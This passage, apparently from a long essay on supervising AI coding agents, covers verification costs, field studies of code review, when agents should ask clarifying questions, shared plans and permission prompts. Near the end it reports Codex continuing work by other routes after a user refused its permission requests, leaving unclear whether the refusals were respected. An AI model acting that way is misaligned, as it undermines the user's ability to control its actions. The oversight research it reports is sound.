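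The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users of coding agents at a Microsoft research organisation. One had found that when agents did overlapping work on the same project, reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

Eight of the 14 usually ran three sessions at once. They sometimes returned to a session to find that the agent had been waiting for an answer. Some developers run more. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes one who runs between three and eight in a grid of terminal windows. Julien Danjou, whose company sells software for merging code, writes in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* that when he has seven sessions running, his real output is what he can review and merge before switching between them wears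 him out. These numbers don't measure fan-out, because people can open more or fewer sessions than they can supervise well.

Long and colleagues also built a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps notes on each session and shows which agent needs attention. In a test with 16 developers on short coding tasks, the tool raised their ticket completion rate by 63%, and at their busiest they supervised one more agent on average. The tool did not significantly improve their sense of control or how well they thought they had redirected the agents. A better display can reduce the time people spend finding the right agent and remembering its task, but they still have to judge the agent's work.

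### When checking is cheaper than doing

How long that judgement takes depends on the task. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), points out that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. A data-processing program can also take about as long to check as to write, because someone else's code can be slow to follow. Some claims take far longer to check than to make. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

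Delegating a task makes sense only if checking and repairing the work takes less effort than doing the task by hand. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) adds up the effort of using the AI, the effort of checking its work, and the expected effort of redoing the work when the check finds an error. Suppose the developer could fix a bug herself in 60 minutes. Instructing an agent takes her ten minutes, checking the fix takes 20, and one time in four she finds an error and does the job herself, which adds 15 minutes on average. The total is 45 minutes, so she saves a quarter of her time. If checking took 40 minutes, the total would be 65, and she would do better to write the fix herself. Errors she misses would add to either total.

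Mathematicians can check a proof with very little work by using a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that mechanically verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. Cunningham notes in *LLM verification* (2025) that mathematicians already use Lean on AI-written proofs, much as programmers run tests on AI-written code. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but that is usually far less work than following a long proof.

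A good test suite can do something similar for code, though somebody has to write it first. Wei describes this as doing some of the work in advance, like preparing the answer key for an exam. If the developer spends three hours on tests that save her 20 minutes per review, she recovers that time after nine changes. If she plans to change the program only once, writing the tests would take more time than it saves.

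Tests can show that a fault exists, but they rarely show that there are no others. The developer can confirm in a minute that an invoice has the wrong date. She would have to consider every time zone, every clock change and every other program that uses the function to confirm that no customer will ever get a wrong date. She can make this easier by rejecting any change she can't follow and asking the agent for a simpler one with evidence that it works. The agent then does more of the work, but she could still approve a change that looks simple and is wrong.

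Some of the most important questions about an agent's work have no quick test. An agent might propose splitting the billing program into five services, and every test might pass, but the team would learn whether the new architecture was a good idea only over the following months, as they tried to change it. In research, an experiment can run flawlessly and still answer a question that wasn't worth asking. Unwritten requirements are even harder to check, because neither the agent nor the tests account for them. Danjou gives the example of a correct rewrite of a feature that the company is going to drop next quarter.

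*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of having people verify it, so companies have a growing incentive to use output that nobody has checked. If an invoice fix costs £1 in computing and £40 in review time, skipping the review immediately saves £40 of the £41, while the cost of a bad fix may not appear for months.

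## What happened to code review when agents wrote the code

A company whose agents write more than its reviewers can read must assign more reviewers, let the work wait, or check less of it. Field studies from 2025 and 2026 found companies doing all three. The most detailed of these followed one company for 28 months, with records of both the code and the reviews.

### One company's attempt to double its output

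He et al. studied a mid-sized company whose software helps other businesses support their customers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity as merged pull requests per engineer per month, and it did not limit how much each person could spend on AI coding tools. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who had used AI and when.

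The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. These totals don't show how much of the increase came from AI, because other things at the company changed too. Comparing AI users with non-users would also mislead, because early adopters had already been producing far more than their colleagues.

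The researchers therefore used a method called staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose a developer who opens 20 pull requests a month starts using AI in August and then opens 26, while colleagues whose AI use hasn't changed go from 20 to 22. Her output rose by six and theirs by two, so the estimated effect of AI is four extra pull requests a month. If a new company policy raised everyone's output in August, the subtraction would remove its effect. The method is "staggered" because developers started using AI in different months. The researchers aligned each person's records to their first month of AI use and averaged the results.

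This method works only if, without AI, the AI users' output would have changed in the same way as their colleagues'. Output was flat in the months before people started using AI, which supports that assumption. But if developers also decided to work harder in the month they started, the estimate of AI's effect would include the effect of that extra effort.

The researchers' main estimate is that output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time, because they attribute the company-wide surge of early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI use. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than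 its size.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers who had to double their number of pull requests did not do so simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests. The added code may still have been wordier than necessary, since the number of files in each pull request barely changed.

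### More approvals, few more comments

By April 2026, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%. Many pull requests received both kinds of review. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that people approved without a comment stayed at about half.

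The total number of pull requests was growing so fast that percentages alone don't show how much reviewing people did. The next table converts the percentages into approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests.

| Human review | Before the increase | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

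People did more reviewing than before and commented on more pull requests, but the number of reviews with comments grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

This is what would happen if each reviewer had a fixed amount of time for careful work and dealt with the rest quickly. But comments are an imperfect sign of care. A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong may leave no comment, while a remark about a spelling mistake counts as substantive. People would also have had less to point out if the AI reviewers had already caught the small mistakes. People did give less written feedback per pull request, and they probably read less closely too.

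The company doesn't seem to have reviewed AI-written code less carefully than code written by people. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge or rejection. The number of review rounds was the same, so repeated corrections don't explain the extra time. Reviewers may have needed longer to understand the code, or developers may have given AI the more complicated changes.

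The company's overall merge delays grew during 2025. They then shrank because more pull requests skipped substantive review, and late in the study the company had begun approving some of them automatically. At the peak, the slowest tenth of all merged pull requests took about 66 hours or more from first commit to merge. For those with a substantive review, the same threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

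### What merge and revert rates can show

If reviewers had started approving bad code on a large scale, someone would have had to undo or repair it. He and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. Developers opened bug fixes in the same project more often in the week or two after merging AI-written code than after other merges, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same amount. They were busier in general and did not spend an unusual share of their time on repairs.

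The merge rate gradually fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that developers abandoned or reviewers rejected therefore rose from 9% to 15%. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality if reviewers have changed what they accept.

The revert and repair figures are better evidence, and they suggest that quality didn't fall suddenly. If half the new code had been broken, the developers would have noticed within two weeks. But a revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of patching it. Suppose the edit to the invoice date function causes payroll errors that appear only at the end of the month. The developer would find them after the two-week window had closed, and she might fix them in a pull request that doesn't mention the original change. The study had no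 records of customer-facing failures, which could have revealed such cases.

One figure is evidence to the contrary. After allowing for AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. Developers may have been fixing old bugs they had never had time for, or new ones. The researchers couldn't tell which because they didn't have the company's issue tracker.

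Poor maintainability is even harder to detect. An agent that can't find the existing date function may write another one, and both may work correctly. The problem appears a year later, when the tax rules change and a developer updates only one of them. Counting reverts won't detect the duplication, and when fewer people read the code, fewer know that there are two functions.

This company is also an unusually favourable case, with generous AI budgets and many new projects. The gain from adopting AI was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. A bank with thirty-year-old software might have less extra code to review, but each change could be harder to check.

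### More code, little more finished software

Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton used the same general method on a much larger sample. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, their data covered more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026. It came from Jellyfish, which sells tools for tracking engineering work.

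After companies adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The rate at which teams closed tasks and larger features in their planning systems did not change significantly, and neither did the size or complexity of those tasks. A small increase in finished software could have gone undetected, but not one as large as 30%.

Review became slower and more demanding. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of pull requests for which reviewers required changes nearly doubled, and comments per pull request rose by 35%. The share of employees who took part in review rose by 14%, while total employment did not change significantly.

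With 23% more pull requests and 14% more reviewers, each reviewer would have had about 8% more to handle. Even a rise that small can cause a long delay if reviewers are already busy. In the simple queue described earlier, going from 4 changes a day to 4.32 would lengthen the average wait from one day to nearly a day and a half. Each review probably also took longer, since reviewers sent back so many more changes.

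The 35% rise in comments per pull request may come mostly from AI agents, which were leaving 23.3% of all review comments by March 2026. If the 35% includes their comments, and AI had left almost none before, then people's own comments per pull request rose by only about 4%.

Chen and Stratton think better AI code could shrink the bottleneck, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026), though they saw no sign of this yet. An earlier version of their paper, based on 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, also found no significant rise in features shipped. But Jellyfish wrote at the time that pull requests were moving faster and cycle times were shrinking. The later figures may differ because they isolate agents that write and submit code, whereas much of the earlier AI use was probably assistants completing code a person was already writing.

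A similar gap between code and finished software appears among individual developers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched developers who adopted AI with similar ones who had not, then compared their subsequent commits, which are saved sets of changes. Autocomplete tools raised commits by 40%, adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. MIT Sloan reports that these developers produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

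Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a "weak-link" model, in which software needs both AI's work and people's work and a shortage of either one holds back the result. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This number describes how easily one kind of work can replace the other, with zero meaning that it can't replace it at all. A standard formula shows what 0.25 implies if both kinds of work count equally, which is an assumption made here for simplicity:

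output = (½ × AI work⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Human work, AI work and output all start at 1. If AI work rises to 2.8, matching the 180% increase in commits, and human work stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Unlimited AI work would raise it by 26%. With AI work at 2.8, 10% more human work would increase the gain from 24% to 36%. At that point, as with Amdahl's law, a little more human work raises output more than any further amount of AI work.

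Some of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Agents may save their work more often than people do, and one release can contain ten changes or a hundred. IT Brew reports that, for interactive agents alone, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, so the tools look many times more useful when judged by lines of code than by releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. Total usage is a limited measure too, because people have only so much time to use apps.

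It is also uncertain how much of the human bottleneck is review. Jellyfish lists gathering requirements, making design decisions, testing and deployment as other steps that can hold software back. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* adds legal compliance and decisions about what to build. It also cites data from CircleCI, which sells software for building and testing code, that show a lot of activity on unfinished work but flat or falling activity on the main version of the code. Chen and Stratton's data support the claim about review most directly because they show longer waits and more requests for changes. But a team could speed up its reviews and still wait for somebody to decide which feature to build.

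Merges doubled at the company that wanted to double its pull requests. Review did not prevent this because much of the new code bypassed human reviewers. It is not known whether the company also finished twice as many features, because the researchers had no record of them. The companies Chen and Stratton studied seem to have relied more on people. By March 2026, 80% of them used some form of AI review, but people still wrote most of the comments. A company that insists on human review may therefore see delays, while one that relaxes the requirement may see any problems only later, or never.

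### Results that depend on the measure

Most of these sources agree that AI increases the amount of code and that review takes longer, but their estimates of the delay vary widely. The largest comes from Faros AI, another company that sells software for tracking engineering work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports Faros AI's 2025 data on over 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, and their review time was 91% longer.

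| Source | What it compares | Change in delay |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | AI-written and other pull requests by the same developer in the same month | About 20% longer from first human review to merge or rejection |
| Chen and Stratton | Companies before and after they adopted agents | 49% longer from submission to merge |
| Faros AI | Teams with high AI adoption | 91% longer in review |

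The 20% figure leaves out much of the congestion. If AI-written pull requests fill the review queue, human-written ones wait longer too, so comparing the two within the same month misses the delay they share. The 49% figure includes that shared delay. The 91% figure may also reflect other differences between teams, such as busier teams being more eager to adopt AI. Faros AI's pull requests were also 154% larger on average, whereas He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size.

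Quality figures also depend on the measure. Faros AI recorded 9% more bugs in teams with high AI adoption, whereas the study by He and colleagues found a steady revert rate. But if the Faros teams also merged 98% more pull requests, they had about 45% fewer bugs per pull request. The total matters to users who encounter the bugs, while a manager comparing human and AI code needs the rate.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares pull requests from early 2024, before agents were widely used, with those from late 2025 to mid-2026. By the end of the later period, at least 17% showed traceable signs of AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such signs, the same share as in early 2024, but a smaller share of those with them. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which shows that the counting method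 can change the result.

Suppose nine developers each submit ten AI-written pull requests, and colleagues review 80% of them. A tenth developer submits 200, and colleagues review 30%. The review rate is about 46% if every pull request counts equally, but 75% if every developer counts equally, which is close to the 80% for other code. The lower figure describes the typical AI-written pull request, and the higher one describes the typical developer. The lower figure is more useful for estimating how much unread code is entering a project, but it doesn't show that developers generally skip review when they use AI.

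The study also separates "fleet operators", accounts that use automation to submit large numbers of pull requests. Their review rate fell below 30%. A low rate could mean that projects merged or rejected this code without reading it, but only merging it would put unread code into use.

The number of comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell to roughly half its early-2024 level, while Chen and Stratton found 35% more comments per pull request. Both can happen when pull requests grow faster than the number of comments on them, so the code's author gets more feedback even though reviewers pay less attention to each line. For example, if a pull request grows from 100 lines to 250 and its comments rise from two to three, it has 50% more comments but 40% fewer per line.

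*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found little evidence that those who used AI for review, or often saw its comments, had less difficulty with the volume of reviews. One possible reason is that AI comments also need checking. One developer interviewed for the study would go to the line of code that an AI comment referred to and verify the comment there. Another had agents collect and rank the comments across his pull requests, then went through the resulting report himself. The survey can't rule out a benefit, however, because the people with the longest queues may have been the most likely to turn to AI.

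### Open-source maintainers

Open-source projects publish their code and often accept changes from strangers, and the maintainers who decide what goes in are often volunteers. With an agent, a stranger can now produce a plausible change in minutes and lose nothing if it is bad, but a maintainer still has to read it to find out. In a company, employees who send a colleague too much code still have to work with that colleague, and their manager can ask them to slow down.

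Scientific American reports that some open-source projects have seen a rise in low-quality AI submissions that take up their core developers' time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which analyses what practitioners write about review, includes a similar complaint from someone who spends 60% of their time on code reviews "instead of actually building things". Such posts are evidence that the problem exists, but they may overstate how common it is, because people who are satisfied with their reviews have less reason to write about them.

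Research that He and colleagues cite supports the complaints. Xu and others found in 2025 that the extra output from AI-assisted programming leaves maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. Other studies that He and colleagues cite found that people accept agents' pull requests less often than human ones, but merge the ones they accept faster. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests were merged as often as others but took longer to merge. The results could differ because of the kind of change, since a small documentation fix needs little discussion. They could also differ because of who submits the change, since an employee knows what the team wants and can answer a reviewer's questions.

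Some maintainers have responded by limiting what they review. *the final bottleneck*, a software developer's blog post, describes how the open-source project Pi automatically closes pull requests from anyone it doesn't already trust. Pi also takes "OSS vacations", or breaks from open-source work. The post presents this as one way to cope when one step in a process becomes much faster than the rest, because it reduces incoming work until the people at later steps can handle it.

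A rule like Pi's saves time but also rejects good work. Suppose a volunteer has four hours a week and spends half an hour on each review, so she can review eight pull requests. She receives 24, of which three are worth merging. If she picks eight at random, she will find one of the three on average. Now suppose six of the 24 come from people she trusts, including two of the three good ones. If she reviews only those six and closes the rest unread, she finds two good changes in three hours but rejects the third.

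The rule works in this example because her trusted contributors send better changes than strangers do. It would work less well if they also began sending agent-written code they hadn't read. The rule also makes it harder for the project to find new maintainers, because a newcomer can no longer earn trust just by sending a good change. Pi's maintainers have to learn whom to trust in some other way, such as by discussing a problem with people before they write any code, which also takes time.

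## Agreeing on the task: questions and shared plans

A pull request that does the wrong thing takes at least as long to review as one that does the right thing. Suppose the invoice agent assumes that "fix the invoice dates" includes the 4,000 invoices the company has already sent. The developer reads the change for half an hour before she rejects it. She then spends another half hour explaining what she wanted and checking that the agent has removed the extra code. If the agent had asked her before the run, answering would have taken five minutes, including getting back to her own work.

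### When a question is worth asking

Let p be the chance that the agent has misunderstood the task, q the chance that an answer would put it right, L the cost of the mistake and c the cost of interrupting her. If the agent doesn't ask, the misunderstanding costs p × L on average. If it asks, she always pays c, and the mistake still happens when her answer doesn't help, so the average cost is c + p × (1 − q) × L. Asking is cheaper when:

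p × q × L > c

In the example, L is 60 minutes and c is 5 minutes. If q is 0.9 and p is 0.2, a question saves 10.8 minutes of wasted work on average, which is more than c, so the agent should ask. If p is 0.05, it saves only 2.7 minutes, so the agent should go ahead without asking. The saving equals c when p is about 9%.

Horvitz's LookOut made a similar comparison, but it needed two thresholds because it could also do nothing when a meeting seemed unlikely. A coding agent that already has a task can't choose to do nothing, so it needs only one.

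The threshold is lower once the agent has already interrupted her. If a second question adds only one minute, it is worth asking when the chance of a misunderstanding is above about 2%. An agent should therefore collect its questions and ask them together.

The rule works only if the agent's estimates are roughly right. If the true chance of a misunderstanding is 20% and the agent puts it at 5%, it doesn't ask, and she loses a net 5.8 minutes per task on average. If the true chance is 5% and the agent puts it at 20%, it asks, and she loses 2.3 minutes. Underestimating the chance is also harder to avoid, because an agent that has misread a request may see nothing unclear in it.

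An agent can misjudge L just as badly. It may treat rewriting the stored invoices as a routine edit because it doesn't know that customers have already filed them with their tax returns. If undoing the damage would take ten hours, even a 1% chance of a misunderstanding justifies a five-minute question.

A simpler rule is for the agent to ask only when it is stuck. Of the 50 loops that Macedo classified, 74% specify the states in which the agent should stop, and "blocked" is one of the states he recommends. This rule doesn't catch misunderstandings, though, because an agent that has misread the request can finish the wrong task without getting stuck.

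### Whether agents notice what is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether coding agents notice that a request is incomplete. GPT-4o reduced each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified to a vague summary that left out details a programmer would need. GPT-4o also played the user, answering only from the full issue and the names of the files to change.

In one experiment, each agent received either a full issue or a summary and could ask questions. The mildest instruction told agents to ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest told them that their success depended on having all the details.

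| Model | Didn't ask when details were missing (mild → strong instruction) | Asked when nothing was missing (mild → strong instruction) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% → 18% | 8% → 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% → 10% | 0% → 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% → 66% | 0% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% → 94% | 30% → 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% → 6% | 46% → 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

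Under the strong instruction, only Sonnet 4 asked about most incomplete requests without also asking about many complete ones. Llama asked about nearly every request, and DeepSeek asked less when the instruction encouraged questions more strongly. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it performs about as well as Sonnet 4 on the original benchmark, so being good at coding evidently doesn't make a model good at noticing gaps in a request.

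Questions can be worthwhile even when misunderstandings are rare, if the agent can tell clear requests from unclear ones. Suppose 5 requests in 100 would lead to a misunderstanding, and questions and misunderstandings take as much time as before. An agent that asked every time would take up 230 more minutes of the developer's time than it saved. An agent with Sonnet 4's rates under the strong instruction would ask about seven questions, four of them useful, and save her about 190 minutes.

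Real savings would probably be smaller. Vague issues written by real users tend to contain more code and error messages than these summaries, which may make the gaps harder to detect. The models are also old, and newer ones may detect more of these gaps.

In another experiment, the researchers required the agents to ask questions. All six models solved significantly more issues than they had from the summaries alone, by as much as 74%, but fewer than when they were given the full issue. Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of what it had been with the full issue, compared with 59% for DeepSeek and 54% for Llama.

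These percentages make the answers look more effective than they were. Suppose an agent solves 50 issues with full information, 30 from the summaries and 40 after asking questions. It has reached 80% of its full-information result, but the answers closed only half of the 20-issue gap left by the summaries.

The best questions were specific, and the user could answer them. For an issue about a method that failed on a certain kind of input, Sonnet 4 asked which method failed and asked for an example that should have worked. Llama asked general questions, such as whether there were any workarounds, and learned little. DeepSeek often asked about code details that someone reporting a bug wouldn't know, and such questions have a low q in the rule above.

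The two Sonnet models usually read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 got almost as much information from four questions as Qwen did from six. This suggests the best time to ask is often a few minutes into the task, when the agent has read enough to ask a good question but hasn't yet built anything on a wrong assumption.

Answers don't help much if the agent doesn't use them. Qwen obtained the locations of the faulty files in 19% of issues, but often searched the code for them anyway. It solved 52% of these issues and 55% of the others. Answers didn't shorten Sonnet 4's work either. It took about 75 steps with questions and 65 without.

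The simulated user was also easier to deal with than a real one, because it replied at once and could see the full issue. The invoice developer may be in a meeting, or may not know which date the tax rules require. The first problem raises c and the second lowers q, so the experiment probably overstates how much a question is worth in practice.

Newer studies look more closely at which kinds of human input help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different types of information improve an agent's chance of completing a software task and uses the results to train agents to ask better questions. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests five models in six domains, including coding, and varies how much the human takes part.

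In one task, a customer asked to move to the cheapest flight the day after the original booking but didn't mention the cabin. Working alone, the agent wrongly kept the customer in business class. Working as an equal partner, it asked, learned that the customer wanted economy, and booked the right flight. When the human led the task and the agent assisted, the result was also right, but the conversation took 50% more turns.

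When humans and agents worked as equal partners, they completed up to 65.4% of the benchmark tasks that agents had failed alone. Giving the human more than an equal role brought smaller gains and sometimes made results worse. The 65.4% is the best case, so a typical coding team should expect less.

### Planning together

An agent can ask only about what it knows it is unsure of. A written plan can also show the developer which assumptions the agent made without noticing.

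*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. A lead agent first decides whether the user's request is clear enough and asks a question if it isn't. It then writes a plan in plain-language steps and assigns each step to a more specialised agent. For a request to make a table of recent papers, one agent would search for the papers and another would write the table.

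The user can rewrite, add or delete steps, or comment on the plan to get a new version. Nothing runs until the user accepts the plan. During the run, the lead agent keeps checking whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still makes sense. If the plan needs to change, it drafts a new one for the user to approve. It can also give the user a step that the agents can't do, such as solving a CAPTCHA.

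Showing the user a plan can help even when the request is clear. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a laptop charger. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only the manufacturer's website sells the official one. The agent has no reason to ask where to look, yet the user can correct the plan in a few words.

The researchers tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing the web and working with files. Without a user, the agents answered 30.3% correctly. With a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question, they answered 51.9% correctly. They asked the user for help during the run in only 10% of tasks. However, the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, because the agents hadn't produced one. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better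 plans.

Twelve people also tried the system in hour-long sessions. They often edited plans before the run, usually to add personal preferences. One wanted the agent to ask about budget and diet before recommending restaurants, and two preferred to get several questions at once. Ten of the twelve also changed something during the run, with mixed success. Some were annoyed that the agent carried on as if they hadn't changed anything.

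These people couldn't anticipate everything they would want, so a plan they could edit only at the start would have been too rigid. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system designed around this problem. It is a document editor for scientists with a built-in agent, and its users move back and forth between planning and doing the work.

A researcher highlights a question in her notes, and the agent proposes several plans. She chooses one and edits it like any other list. A switch beside each step assigns it to her or to the agent. In the paper's example, the agent finds relevant topics, the researcher picks a few papers she knows are important, and the agent searches for more like them. If she rewrites a step so that the later ones no longer make sense, the agent replaces them.

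She can run the whole plan or one step at a time, and the agent stops when it reaches a step assigned to her. She can also correct the result of a step before the next one uses it, for example by removing an irrelevant paper, which keeps errors from compounding. If the results give her a better idea, she can change the rest of the plan and run it again from there.

Dividing the steps also lets people keep the work they want to do themselves. The team interviewed nine doctoral students, who wanted help finding and understanding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One said that ideas came from reading and tinkering. The invoice developer might likewise choose to research the tax rules herself and leave the tests to the agent.

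Sixteen researchers then compared Cocoa with a chat window that used the same model and search tools, on tasks from their own projects. They found Cocoa easier to steer and about as easy to use. In a week-long trial, seven other researchers valued being able to divide the steps between themselves and the agent. The chat window had no editable plan, so it's unclear how much of the benefit in the comparison came from planning beforehand and how much from correcting results along the way. The comparison also relied on participants' ratings, and people can feel in control of work that is wrong.

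### Plans that look right

A shared plan prevents mistakes only if people notice what is wrong with it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant planned six everyday tasks and carried them out in a simulation. The researchers chose the tasks so that three plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the assistant's actions, some could do both, and some neither.

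The table shows the results for the 63 people who could do neither. They only said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

| Task | Initial plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
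| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Between 79% and 94% of people trusted each plan, but the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. On average, people trusted the flawed plans about as much as the correct ones. The researchers suggest that the plans were convincing because they were clearly organised and covered most of what the user had asked for.

Some of this trust was reasonable. The credit card plan was flawed by the researchers' standards, but the assistant still made the payment correctly 78% of the time. The study counted anyone who trusted that plan as mistaken. Trust in the currency plan was more clearly misplaced. That plan put two transactions into one step, and the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one of them.

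Participants who could edit the currency plan had a chance to split that step in two. The success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%, so most either missed the problem or failed to fix it. Editing also damaged some good plans. In the alarm task, 89% to 95% of runs succeeded when people couldn't edit the plan, compared with 75% to 82% when they could.

Across all six tasks, 54% of runs succeeded when people could change nothing, 47% when they could edit only the plan, and 56% when they could change both the plan and the actions. None of these differences was statistically significant. People who edited plans found the work more mentally demanding and were less confident in the plans, but they were no better at telling good plans from bad.

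The study may underestimate what an expert could do with a plan. The participants were crowd workers whose only financial stake was a 5p bonus for each good plan and each correct result. The rule of one action per step was also specific to this assistant, though a tutorial had explained it. A developer who knows her billing system should be better at finding a flaw in a plan to change it. Current models are also much stronger than GPT-3.5-turbo and probably write better plans, but any flaws that remain may be harder to find.

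### When the plan is not enough

Reviewing a plan works best for catching mistakes about what the task should include. The developer can strike out the stored invoices in seconds because the plan names them. Plan review works badly for mistakes the agent makes while carrying out a sensible step. In the trip task, the plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct its actions raised the success rate from about 5% to 22%. Of all the plans that He, Demartini and Gadiraju rated as high-quality, about a third led to a wrong result.

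Similarly, the developer can't tell from the line "Change the date function" whether the new code will handle clock changes correctly or whether the change could affect payroll. To learn about payroll from the plan, the developer would need a list of everything that uses the function, which the agent can write only after reading the code.

She also learns little from a plan when each step depends on what the agent finds in the previous one. If nobody knows why the dates are wrong, she can't sensibly approve a fix, but she can approve a search for the cause and then plan the fix once she has seen the evidence. For very small tasks, a plan may not be worth reading. If the agent only has to correct the spelling of a label, looking at the result is quicker.

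Approving a plan could also make her less careful later if she feels she has already checked the work. In the earlier example, a reviewer who read for 10 minutes instead of 30 would miss nearly three times as many defects. Planning saves review time more safely when it leaves her with less code to read. For example, if she removes changes to stored invoices from the plan, the agent never writes that code and she never has to review it.

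## Approving actions before they run

After the developer has approved the plan, some of its steps may still need separate permission. Suppose the invoice agent is about to run a command that updates the customer database. Before the command runs, the software around the agent checks it against a set of rules. Depending on the rules, the software runs the command, blocks it, or shows it to the developer and asks whether to allow it. This request is called a permission prompt.

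A developer who refuses an agent's request may mean "don't use this command" or "don't do this at all", and agents usually respond by looking for another way to finish the task. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission prompts and surveyed 115 others. One interviewee had refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend giving users one way to refuse a single action and another to rule out a whole approach.

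Approving a command can be just as uncertain, because the prompt often doesn't explain what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and listed uninformative prompts as a contributing cause in 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. In 80 of the reports, the user had turned on auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking. These are all reports of problems, so they don't show how often uninformative prompts or auto-approve cause harm.

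### Five ways to control actions

A developer who has to approve every action has the most chances to stop a mistake, but also the most prompts to read. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said this defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

An allow-list reduces the number of prompts by naming actions that can run without approval, such as reading project files or running the tests. It works best for narrow commands that do nearly the same thing each time. A rule that allows any Python program is much riskier, because a Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger.

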